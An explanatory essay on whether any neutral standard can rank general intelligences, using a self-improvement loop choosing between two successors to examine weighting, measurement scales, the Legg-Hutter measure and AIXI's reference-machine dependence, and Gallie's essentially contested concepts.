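# Is there a neutral standard for being a better general intelligence?

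## What it means for a self-improving system to get better

A self-improving AI system changes itself or builds its successor, then uses the result to make further changes, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Much of the current work uses automated research loops, in which AI proposes a change to an AI system, tests the changed version, and keeps or rejects it. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. Evaluating and selecting changes requires a standard for what counts as better. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can state such a standard for general intelligence without taking a side on what matters most.

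Suppose a self-improvement loop has produced two candidate successors and can keep only one. System A scores 90 out of 100 on a test of mathematics and 60 on a test of giving people advice. System B scores 60 on mathematics and 90 on advice. Their parent, the version they both descend from, scored 60 on each. Both successors are clearly better than the parent, but it is much less clear which one the loop should keep. That depends on the evaluator, meaning the test, score or judge that decides whether a successor stays.

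Real loops can do more than pick a single winner. Some keep an archive of past versions, as Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Their own method merges compatible parts of several candidates into one descendant. An archive mostly postpones the choice, since the loop still has to divide its effort among the versions in it. Merging avoids the choice only if the resulting system has both strengths. A loop can also keep neither candidate. *Third Eye* (2026), a paper on repeated updates, recommends using the unchanged parent as the baseline for every such decision, because a good score now can hide a loss at the next update. In its comparison of 32 runs, a rule that accepted some of the updates did no better than keeping the parent.

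### Dominance and weighting

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. A and B both dominate the parent, but neither dominates the other. Dominance therefore gives a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. A total ordering ranks every pair, either with one system ahead or with the two level.

The common way to turn a partial ordering into a total one is to weight the tests, which means choosing how much each counts towards a total score. Let mathematics count for a share *w* and advice for the rest, 1 − *w*. A's total is then 60 + 30*w* and B's is 90 − 30*w*. A leads when *w* is above one half, B leads when it is below, and they tie at exactly one half, so the ranking of A and B depends on the weighting. Both successors beat the parent, whose total is always 60, under any weighting that counts both tests.

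Leaving a test out gives it a weight of zero. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the benchmarks behind recent forecasts of self-improvement typically have answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Mathematics suits that kind of marking far better than advice does. A loop that can use only such tests in effect sets *w* to 1 and will keep A, though perhaps no one decided that advice does not matter.

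### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for where such a process could lead. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined putting a "good enough" machine to work on designing a better one. His 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

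His definition needs no weighting, because it requires the machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity. Someone who cares only about mathematics and someone who cares only about advice would both rank the machine above every human being. They might disagree about whether some activities, such as consoling a friend, count as intellectual, but this wouldn't change the ranking if the machine surpassed people at everything either of them proposed.

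The steps toward such a machine may still require a weighting of abilities. Good wrote that machines had the advantage over people in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination. As with A and B, neither was better at everything. His argument also depends on machines designing "even better machines", but his definition compares machines with people, so it gives no way to rank two machines with different strengths. If each successor dominated its parent and never had a rival, no weighting would be needed. It becomes necessary once a gain in one ability comes with a loss in another, or two successors beat the parent in different ways. The weighting also can't change freely between rounds. A loop that selects for mathematics in one round and advice in the next could replace B with A and then A with B, recording two improvements but ending with the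 system it started with.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, pointed out that Good's argument tacitly assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Chalmers then rebuilt the argument without that assumption. His version requires a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with G. People must also be able to create a system with more G than they have, and there must be a further capacity H, one "that we care about", which rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If the first system people create has 1.1 times the human level of G, each later generation can multiply G by at least 1.1 again, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

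This approach doesn't require a notion of general intelligence, but H is chosen according to what people care about, and whether H rises with G is an open question. Chalmers thought that a measure of intelligence might correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with wisdom. If programming ability correlates with mathematical ability, there is a reason to keep A when the loop is meant to increase G as fast as possible. The quality of advice will then improve only to the extent that it correlates with G.

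Being good at making further improvements is a different property from being good at tasks, but choosing between successors on that basis still requires a standard for what counts as an improvement. Liu and colleagues warn that gains in what an agent can do need not make it better at producing the next gains, and Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise separate gains on tasks from improvements in the procedure that makes the updates. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers can show that the procedure has improved only by running the old and revised versions under comparable conditions and seeing which produces better updates afterwards. If A's descendants gain in mathematics and B's in advice, however, researchers must still decide which gain is better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in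 Agentic AI* (2026) rightly treats how reliably a loop picks out real improvements as a problem of its own, but nobody can count the loop's errors before defining an improvement.

### Ordinal and interval scales

A weighting adds scores together, and adding makes sense only for some kinds of number. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order means anything, so any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured, so one may change only the unit and the zero point, by a rule of the form *x′* = *ax* + *b*. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true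 zero, so "twice as long" makes sense. Stevens held that, strictly, averages need at least an interval scale. He described intelligence as something psychologists assess on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones.

The difference matters for A and B, whose plain averages are both 75. If the advice test is only ordinal, we can relabel B's 90 as 70 and leave every 60 alone without changing the order, but A then leads by 75 to 65. If we relabel the 90 as 100 instead, B leads by 80 to 75.

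An interval scale rules out that trick but still permits doubling every score on the advice test. This turns A's scores into 90 and 120 and B's into 60 and 180, which puts B ahead. Choosing a unit therefore amounts to weighting the tests. Adding mathematics scores to advice scores requires a rate of exchange between the two, and neither scale contains one.

Stevens granted that averaging ordinal scores often "leads to fruitful results", and *On Measurement Scales*, a later paper in the philosophy of measurement, argues that the ordinal/interval distinction is too blunt to guide measurement. This is a fair defence of averaging scores on a single test, since roughly interval scores support roughly sound averages. But it does not establish how large a gain on one test should offset a loss on another.

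Choosing the better of two versions of a system would require only an ordinal scale of general intelligence, if there were one. Claiming an intelligence explosion also requires a meaningful measure of how large each gain is. Chalmers observed that for any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Suppose four generations score 100, 200, 400 and 800. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, they score about 6.6, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6, so their order is the same but each gain is only one point. Chalmers's remedy was to admit only measures that fit intuitive judgments of intelligence well enough. *Can intelligence explode?* (Hutter, 2012) examined what an intelligence explosion could mean.

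### Convention, purpose and values

A standard of improvement can fail to be neutral without taking sides, because it rests on an arbitrary convention or on a purpose someone has chosen. It can also fail because it rests on a partisan value choice.

Measuring length in inches is a convention. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), in setting out Stevens's approach, calls centimetres equally legitimate, and the choice between them doesn't involve anyone's values. A convention is harmless as long as switching to another doesn't change the verdict, but changing the unit of the advice test did change it. Counting every test equally can go wrong in the same way. If the mathematics test is split into algebra and geometry, and both systems keep their old score on each half, then counting the three tests equally gives A an average of 80 and B an average of 70, although neither system has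 changed.

Once a purpose is specified, whether A or B is better for it is a question of fact. A firm that checks proofs should keep A, a service that advises people about their debts should keep B, and neither has any reason to deny that the other chose well. Someone with no interest in proofs can still agree that A is better for checking them. The question can be hard, and a loop may well end up with an evaluator that serves its stated purpose badly, but people with different values can investigate it together.

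A partisan value choice is a choice of what matters more that informed and reasonable people reject because their values differ. Suppose two people accept every score and have no particular job in mind for the system, but one thinks proving hard theorems is the more important part of intelligence and the other thinks understanding people is. If more test results would lead them to agree, their dispute is factual. If they would still disagree after seeing every result, anyone who chooses a weighting that ranks A above B, or B above A, is siding with one of them.

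You can't tell from the value of *w* why an engineer chose it. They might set it to one half because that was the software's default, because customers ask for the two kinds of help equally often, or because they believe both abilities matter equally. The totals are the same in each case, but a critic could fairly raise different objections to each reason.

### Four views

Some people think there is a neutral measure of general intelligence, and that a self-improving system should keep whichever successor scores higher on it. The best-known candidate is the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight.

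Others regard general intelligence as what W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. People dispute the proper use of such a concept endlessly, but the dispute is real and each side has reasons. On this view, supporters of A and supporters of B both understand the concept, and no definition will end their argument.

A and B may instead be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A loop could then produce successors that are better than the parent, even though none of them is the best.

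The remaining view is that a system can improve only relative to a stated goal. A is better for proving theorems and B for advising people, and there is no fact about which is better in general.

These views differ on three questions. The first is how consistently benchmarks rank one system above another, since A and B are invented and real successors may seldom differ so neatly. The second is whether anyone can combine conflicting benchmark results into one ranking without making a partisan value choice. The third is what automated research loops optimise in practice, whatever their builders say about general intelligence.

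## Measuring intelligence by success across all computable environments

Comparing A and B on mathematics and advice means choosing two tests out of countless possible ones. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, AI researchers now at Google DeepMind, tried to remove that choice by testing an agent on everything a computer can simulate. They condensed a long list of definitions from psychology and AI into one, proposing that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that definition into an equation, the Legg-Hutter score.

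They had a good case for calling the result unbiased. The designers of an ordinary intelligence test choose which kinds of problem to include and how to weight them, and both choices reflect their culture, values and theory of intelligence. Even a very broad test covers only the abilities that people consider important in people. Computation seems to belong to no culture or species, since every general model of it proposed so far can compute the same things. The score also ignores how an agent works inside, so it applies equally to a person, a dog or a program. If the idea succeeds, a research loop could compare A with B without anyone deciding whether proving theorems matters more than giving advice.

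### The formula, term by term

At each step, an agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. The rewards define the goal, so a version of the game that rewards wrong guesses is a different environment.

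The value V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that agent π collects in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. They could have discounted later rewards at a fixed rate, but the rate would have been a free parameter, and they wanted a single definition of intelligence.

The score covers every environment of this kind that a computer can simulate, including those with chance events. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should choose the simple rule, and that agents should on average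 score higher on a measure of intelligence for doing so.

Their yardstick for simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes μ on a particular universal computer, the reference machine. (A universal computer can run any other computer's programs once it has a translator for them.) A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a typical record of a trillion coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which gives the formula

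Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all the environments μ.

Legg and Hutter checked their measure against some simple cases, and the resulting order fits what most people mean by "general". An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low, because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue fails at almost everything else. A program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward outscores Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Programs that remember more of the past, or plan a step ahead, score higher still.

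Every weight is positive, so a system that did at least as well as another in every environment, and better in at least one, would always get the higher score. The weights therefore seem to affect which system ranks higher only for pairs like A and B.

### AIXI and the continuum of intelligence

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that the score uses. It starts by giving each computable environment μ a prior probability of 2^(−K(μ)) of being the one it is in. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that made the observation unlikely become less probable. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the Legg-Hutter score exactly, because no program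 can reliably find the shortest program for an arbitrary object.

The agent with the highest total doesn't necessarily earn the highest reward in each environment. Hibbard (2014) remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that you would not want to ride in a car driven by universal AI. Google's self-driving system would drive better because its engineers have built in much knowledge about roads, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

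*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score to describe a continuum. In the report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. The report illustrates the level of ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI lies at the far end of the continuum, which increasingly powerful systems can approach but not reach. Because the continuum is smooth, the report can leave the exact thresholds open and require only that ASI score significantly higher than AGI.

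The report doesn't calculate scores, and it says that it doesn't use the measure literally. Its ASI, like Good's ultraintelligent machine, is better than people in all areas, so comparing it with people hardly requires weights. But the report also expects progress to be uneven, with systems well ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others. Two systems partway between AGI and ASI could therefore differ as A and B do, and their order on the continuum would depend on the weights.

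Genewein and colleagues defend those weights as mathematically motivated from first principles. They acknowledge the possible criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. One could restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, but a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A softer remedy is to choose a different reference machine. They write that this choice may matter in practice "beyond a theoretical nuisance", although theorists often consider it irrelevant because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed overhead.

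### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there were only two environments, one that rewards proving theorems and one that rewards giving good advice. Their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long on one reference machine, and 5 and 3 bits long on another. Agent A scores 0.9 on theorems and 0.6 on advice, and agent B scores 0.6 on theorems and 0.9 on advice.

| Program lengths (theorems, advice) | Weight of theorems | Weight of advice | A's score | B's score |
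|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits, 5 bits | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.131 | 0.103 |
| 5 bits, 3 bits | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.103 | 0.131 |

Changing the machine has the same effect as changing *w* from 0.8 to 0.2 in the earlier weighted average. Both systems behave exactly as before, but a two-bit change in the length of each program is enough to reverse the systems' order.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents and that nobody had found an elegant solution. In the same list of properties, they described the score as free of "any subjective criteria", which is true only if there is an objective way to pick the machine. They had rejected a discount rate because it would be a free parameter, but the reference machine is also a free parameter.

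Even with a fixed overhead, the choice of machine can change how agents rank. If each of two machines can translate the other's programs by adding *c* bits, switching machines can change an environment's weight, and therefore an agent's total score, by a factor of up to 2^*c* in either direction. The order of two agents is guaranteed to stay the same only when one scores more than 2^(2*c*) times as much as the other. That ratio is 16 for *c* = 2 and over a million for *c* = 10. In the top row of the table, A leads by a ratio of about 1.27.

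Prediction depends much less on the choice of reference machine, as Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). When a program uses the same kind of prior to predict a computable sequence bit by bit, the total number of mistakes it makes has an upper limit that depends on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. By the invariance theorem, a new reference machine changes that complexity by at most a constant, so it adds only a limited number of mistakes, which hardly matter over an endless sequence.

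The predictor recovers from a bad prior because it observes the correct bit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent observes only the results of the action it took. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it may never learn what its other options would have led to, so its errors about them can last forever. The score cannot recover from a bad prior either, because it is a weighted sum and no evidence comes in to correct the weights.

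### Leike and Hutter's theorems

Leike and Hutter give two constructions that show how bad the choice of reference machine can be. One, the "indifference prior", applies to an agent that cares about only a finite number of steps, *m*, and, in a simple case, has two possible actions, 0 and 1. They modify an ordinary reference machine so that every program begins with an extra string of *m* bits, one for each step. If a bit is 1, the new machine flips the agent's action at the corresponding step before the rest of the program receives it. All these strings are equally long, so each original environment now comes in equally weighted copies, one for every possible pattern of flips. Averaged over the copies, every course of action leads to the same results, so all agents get the same score. The machine is contrived, since it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent's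 lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

Leike and Hutter build the "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε can be any small positive number, so every computable environment still has some weight.

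An AIXI with this prior will follow the policy unless the policy's expected value is very low. While it complies, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture look identical, so it still assigns the punishing one a probability of 1/(1 + ε). Deviating therefore has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If ε is 0.01, deviating is worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI will keep following a policy worth 0.02. In a game of predicting bits, it could get only one in three right throughout its life, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

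These constructions show that AIXI is guaranteed the top score only when AIXI and the measure use the same machine. With a dogmatic prior for a sufficiently bad policy, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. Changing the measure instead of AIXI can also give AIXI a low score. Suppose the measure puts all but a small ε of its weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most ε, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 1 − ε. Some choice of machine also brings any computable policy, even "do nothing", within ε of the maximum score.

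Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already found a simpler way to make the score favour one environment. On his machine, the one-bit program "1" computes the chosen environment, and the programs for all the others begin with a long run of zeros. The chosen environment gets a weight of one half, and lengthening the run of zeros makes the combined weight of the others as small as one likes. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue outranks every agent that plays noticeably worse chess.

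Leike and Hutter's remaining theorem is that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, meaning that no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had already proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but the theorem shows that this doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Any two different policies choose different actions in some situation. Some environment leads to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's choice and 0 forever for anything else. The second policy therefore can't dominate the first, and the same argument works with the two exchanged.

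In the earlier example, A and B both dominate their parent on mathematics and advice, but neither dominates it across all computable environments, because some environment rewards doing exactly what the parent would do. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus that a decision maker should discard dominated options, and say the hard part is choosing among the rest. Across all computable environments, no agent is dominated, so none can be discarded. Every ranking the score produces therefore depends on the weights, even A's lead over its parent.

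### Natural machines and other repairs

The machines in these proofs are contrived, so an obvious reply is to require a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the reference machine's complexity, for instance as measured by its number of states and symbols. They expected switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents, and found that the order of their simple example agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried a practical version of the measure on one simple machine, and minor modifications to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. Some rankings therefore seem fairly stable, but small changes to one machine are a mild test, and the hardest case is ranking closely matched agents with different strengths.

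No one has managed to define what makes a universal machine natural, either. Markus Müller made an attempt in 2010 that Leike and Hutter call remarkable but unsuccessful. He sought a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Hibbard proposed using an ordinary numerical programming language, because its built-in arithmetic would shift the weights toward environments that resemble the physical world. That is a sensible reason for someone who wants agents to do well in the physical world, but it depends on having that purpose.

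Another proposal is to accept a machine only if short compilers can translate programs in both directions between it and an agreed reference machine. This would keep *c* small and exclude the indifference machine for any long-lived agent, since ordinary programs need up to *m* extra bits to run on that machine. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude, because ordinary programs need at most 7 extra bits to run on it when ε is 0.01. The compiler from the dogmatic machine to the reference machine has to include a description of the favoured policy, but that adds very little for a policy as simple as doing nothing.

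A short-compiler rule also needs a reference machine on which to measure the compilers' length. The rule admits machines close to the reference machine, so starting from one that favours theorems admits a different set than starting from one that favours advice. Leike and Hutter recognise that the rule merely moves the choice to another machine. They discuss extra exploration as a partial remedy for AIXI's troubles. For BayesExp, an agent that explores more, the average shortfall from the best reward still available falls to zero in the long run, whatever machine it uses. To achieve this, however, it must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also changes only what the agent does, not the weights in the score.

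Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, replaces numerical weights with votes. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. A rule for counting the votes corresponds to an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments are winning blocs. With infinitely many voters, some ultrafilters let no single environment decide the result, but nobody can write down an explicit example of one. Two of these ultrafilters can also disagree about the same pair of agents, so one still has to choose between them. And if each environment votes once, no finite set of environments is a winning bloc under such a rule, so an agent could succeed at every task anyone has ever set and get no credit for it.

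The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett sees the trouble with reference machines as part of a wider problem. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so any claim about the intelligence of software alone is subjective. On these grounds, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) calls the Legg-Hutter score "highly subjective", along with François Chollet's related measure of how well a system acquires new skills. The hardware objection is weaker when A and B are systems running on known computers, since there is then a fact about what each would do in a given environment, but the weights remain a problem. In the 2025 paper, Bennett counts one system as more adaptable than another if it completes all the same tasks and more. This is again a dominance test, which leaves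 A and B unranked.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Giving every environment the same weight can erase the difference between good and bad methods. David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem of 1997 shows that every optimisation algorithm performs the same when averaged equally over all possible problems of a certain finite kind. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a program has seen 0, 0, 0 and must guess the next binary digit. If the sequences 0000 and 0001 count equally, either guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The same holds after any other opening, so even the cleverest predictor is right half the time on average, the same as a coin toss.

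Hibbard gives a version for agents. He considers environments that have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one, and he gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, so weighting all environments equally doesn't rank A above B, or either above a machine that presses buttons at random. Any score that does rank them has to favour some environments over others.

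Some critics have concluded from the theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply, correctly, that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their score doesn't use. The theorem also gives no reason to think that the actual world is a random draw from all possible ones. If the world has regularities, agents that exploit them do better in it. But the theorem can't establish which unequal weighting is the right one.

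Bennett nevertheless weights tasks equally in his own account of learning, because he thinks anything else would be a "value judgement about goals". He avoids a universal tie because he compares rules for choosing among policies that already fit some known examples. But equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and its effect depends on how one counts the tasks. In Bennett's theory the set of tasks depends on the vocabulary that describes them, so a different vocabulary spreads the weight over different tasks. Similarly, splitting the mathematics test into algebra and geometry put A ahead in the earlier example.

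### Is the choice of machine only a convention?

The choice of reference universal Turing machine can change which of two successors a self-improvement loop keeps. This makes it more than a convention like the choice between inches and centimetres, even though a theorist may well take whichever machine is simplest to describe.

Because each environment contains its own rewards, weights on environments are also weights on goals. On the machine that favours A, theorems count four times as much as advice because the theorem environment has a shorter program. That is no reason for someone who thinks understanding people is the more important part of intelligence to change their mind.

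A defender can answer that the weights are probabilities, and that simple environments count for more because an agent is more likely to face them. Evidence could then, in principle, settle the dispute. Dominitz and Manski reject this reading. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true, and they add that people differ enormously in what they mean by "simple". Hibbard objects that Occam's razor favors short programs as answers, whereas the score uses programs as questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Even correct probabilities wouldn't show how much it matters to handle each situation well. An agent's builders might care more about a rare medical emergency than about a thousand routine bookings.

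Agreeing on a natural machine wouldn't make the weights neutral either. An environment for proving theorems needs little more than axioms and a proof checker, while one for advising people has to contain people or good imitations of them. If the shortest programs for these environments take 10,000 and 1,000,000 bits, theorems outweigh advice by a factor of 2^990,000, and switching to a machine with a compiler of a few hundred bits would barely change the exponent. The ranking of A and B would be extremely stable, but advice would have almost no effect on it.

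Legg and Hutter could say that success in simple environments reveals an ability to learn, which also helps in complicated ones. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about how abilities correlate, like the one psychologists make when they infer a general factor from test scores. It doesn't help compare two systems that are each better at different things. Picking a reference machine may begin as a convention, but using it to keep A and discard B is a partisan value choice if informed people object because they care more about what B does well.

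As a practical alternative to choosing a reference machine, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. The data would then determine much of the weighting that the reference machine determines in theory, and somebody would have to decide which sources are interesting.

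## General intelligence as an essentially contested concept

If two people accept every fact about A and B and still disagree about which is more intelligent, the reason may lie in the concept of intelligence. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, inevitably lead to endless disagreement. He compared two remarks about a picture. If one person says it is painted in oils and another says tempera, examining the paint will show who is right, because they agree about what these words mean. But if someone calls the picture a work of art, an opponent can agree about every brushstroke and still deny it, because the two disagree about what properly counts as art. "A is the more intelligent system" may resemble the remark about art, whereas "A scored 90 in mathematics" resembles the remark about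 oils.

Gallie held that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain some disputes that no argument can resolve. These disputes concern essentially contested concepts, whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about what their proper use is. People who watch a long argument tend to conclude that the two sides just have different interests or tastes and that their reasons are a cover, and Gallie agreed that this can happen.

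### A championship without a score

Gallie explained essentially contested concepts with an invented sport, and writers such as Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, still introduce them that way. The sport resembles skittles, and players only bowl at objects. Each team has its own style, relying mainly on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin, but every team needs some of each. The game has no points, judges or final. The champions are whichever team plays best, and they can lose the title at any time.

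Each team has loyal supporters, and a fine performance or a shrewd comment can win over floating supporters. Gallie calls the team with the largest and loudest following at any moment "the effective champions". Everyone can see which team that is, but supporters of the other teams still call their own team the true champions because they sincerely think it plays best. The teams therefore compete for the title and also disagree about what should earn it.

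A research loop also has effective champions, because the successor that the evaluator keeps becomes the parent of the next generation. B's supporters can admit that A won in this sense without admitting that A is better. Unlike Gallie's sport, a loop usually has a score, but somebody chose that score, and people who would have argued about the champions can argue about that choice.

### Which conditions does intelligence meet?

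One of Gallie's seven conditions for an essentially contested concept is that it must be appraisive, meaning that it credits someone or something with a valued achievement. "Better" plainly meets this condition. "Intelligent" usually does too, although the praise is limited, since one can call a burglar intelligent and wish he were less intelligent. Legg and Hutter could object that their score only measures expected reward and is not a form of praise.

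Legal philosophers have a similar disagreement about law, as van der Burg explains in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept* (2016). Most legal positivists think law can be defined by describing its sources, while most of their opponents think such a definition leaves out the value of legality. Van der Burg calls law a second-order essentially contested concept because people dispute whether it is essentially contested at all. Intelligence looks like another such concept, because those who believe in a neutral measure and those who think the concept is contested disagree about whether intelligence can be fully described without making value judgments.

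The achievement must also be internally complex, though people value it as a whole. It must be variously describable too, meaning that people can rank its parts in different orders of importance without absurdity. Gallie's example was democracy. Some people think it is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Others think it is mainly the equal right of all citizens to reach positions of leadership, or their continuous participation in political life. General intelligence easily meets both conditions, since A's supporters rank proving theorems first and B's supporters rank understanding people first.

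Complexity alone wouldn't cause a dispute. Gallie remarked that when plain facts can be described in several ways, it is usually absurd to insist on one of them. A table with both of A's scores and both of B's is complete, and nobody needs to argue about which column comes first. The dispute starts when someone asks which system did better overall.

One could try to avoid the dispute by not asking which system is the better general intelligence. The legal theorist Kenneth Ehrenberg, as van der Burg reports, suggested that a contested concept can sometimes be divided into parts, some of which are purely descriptive. On this approach, researchers would report performance in mathematics and advice separately and stop talking about general intelligence. This is sensible for many purposes, but a loop that can keep only one successor requires an overall judgment. Van der Burg also replies that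 rival schools often disagree about whether a concept can be divided in this way.

Gallie's fourth condition is that the concept is open, meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as an achievement in ways nobody can predict. On a bad pitch, supporters of the fast bowlers can say that their team has shown what speed can do "when everything seems against it". Skill at chess once seemed strong evidence of intelligence, but after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, many people decided that chess skill showed less than they had thought. If proofs became easy to produce, A's supporters might likewise come to admire choosing a good problem more than solving it. Gallie included this condition because otherwise experience might show that one ranking of the parts was more acceptable to everyone than any other.

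The fifth condition is that people who use the concept know that others contest their use of it and have some appreciation of the others' criteria, so that they use it "both aggressively and defensively". Researchers who propose definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) seem to meet this condition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies Gallie's theory to AGI and finds that the rival parties recognise that the term is contested and use this to their advantage.

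Other people may be less aware of the dispute. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that partisans in real debates often think their own view is the only valid one. Van der Burg agrees and reduces the condition to requiring that people actually argue. On his account, a concept that meets the first four conditions is contestable, and it becomes contested once people argue about it. An engineer who leaves a loop on its default score may never have met anyone who would choose a different one. The concept is still contestable in that case, even though nobody is contesting it, and the loop still keeps A.

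### Is the human mind a shared exemplar?

Gallie saw that a simple confusion could meet all five of these conditions. One team might be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. Both aims are proper, and the teams are rivals only because everyone mistakenly thinks they are playing the same game. He therefore added a sixth condition, that all the styles must derive from an exemplar, such as an early team or a tradition of teams, and that every team must recognise the exemplar's play as the way to play the game. The fast bowlers admired the exemplar's speed and the straight bowlers admired its aim, and each team has developed what it admired.

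He applied this condition loosely to real concepts. The exemplar for democracy is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many different movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution. He admitted that art has no single exemplar, because it has had several independent traditions.

The obvious exemplar for intelligence is the human mind. Good's definition and the Google DeepMind report both measure machines against people, and one of the definitions Aguilera Briones compares uses a well-educated adult as the standard. People can both prove theorems and comfort their friends, so A's supporters and B's supporters can each find what they value most in the same exemplar. But if one group thinks of a great mathematician and the other of a wise grandmother, they are already weighting the features of human thought differently, as Gallie expected people to do with an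 exemplar.

Aguilera Briones does not decide whether AGI meets this condition, saying that the argument doesn't depend on it. The paper's main prediction, that evidence about what systems can do will not settle the dispute by itself, indeed holds either way. But the condition matters for what to do next. If the disputants share an exemplar, they have a real disagreement about how best to follow it, but if they are only using one word for several things, they could end much of the dispute by choosing clearer words.

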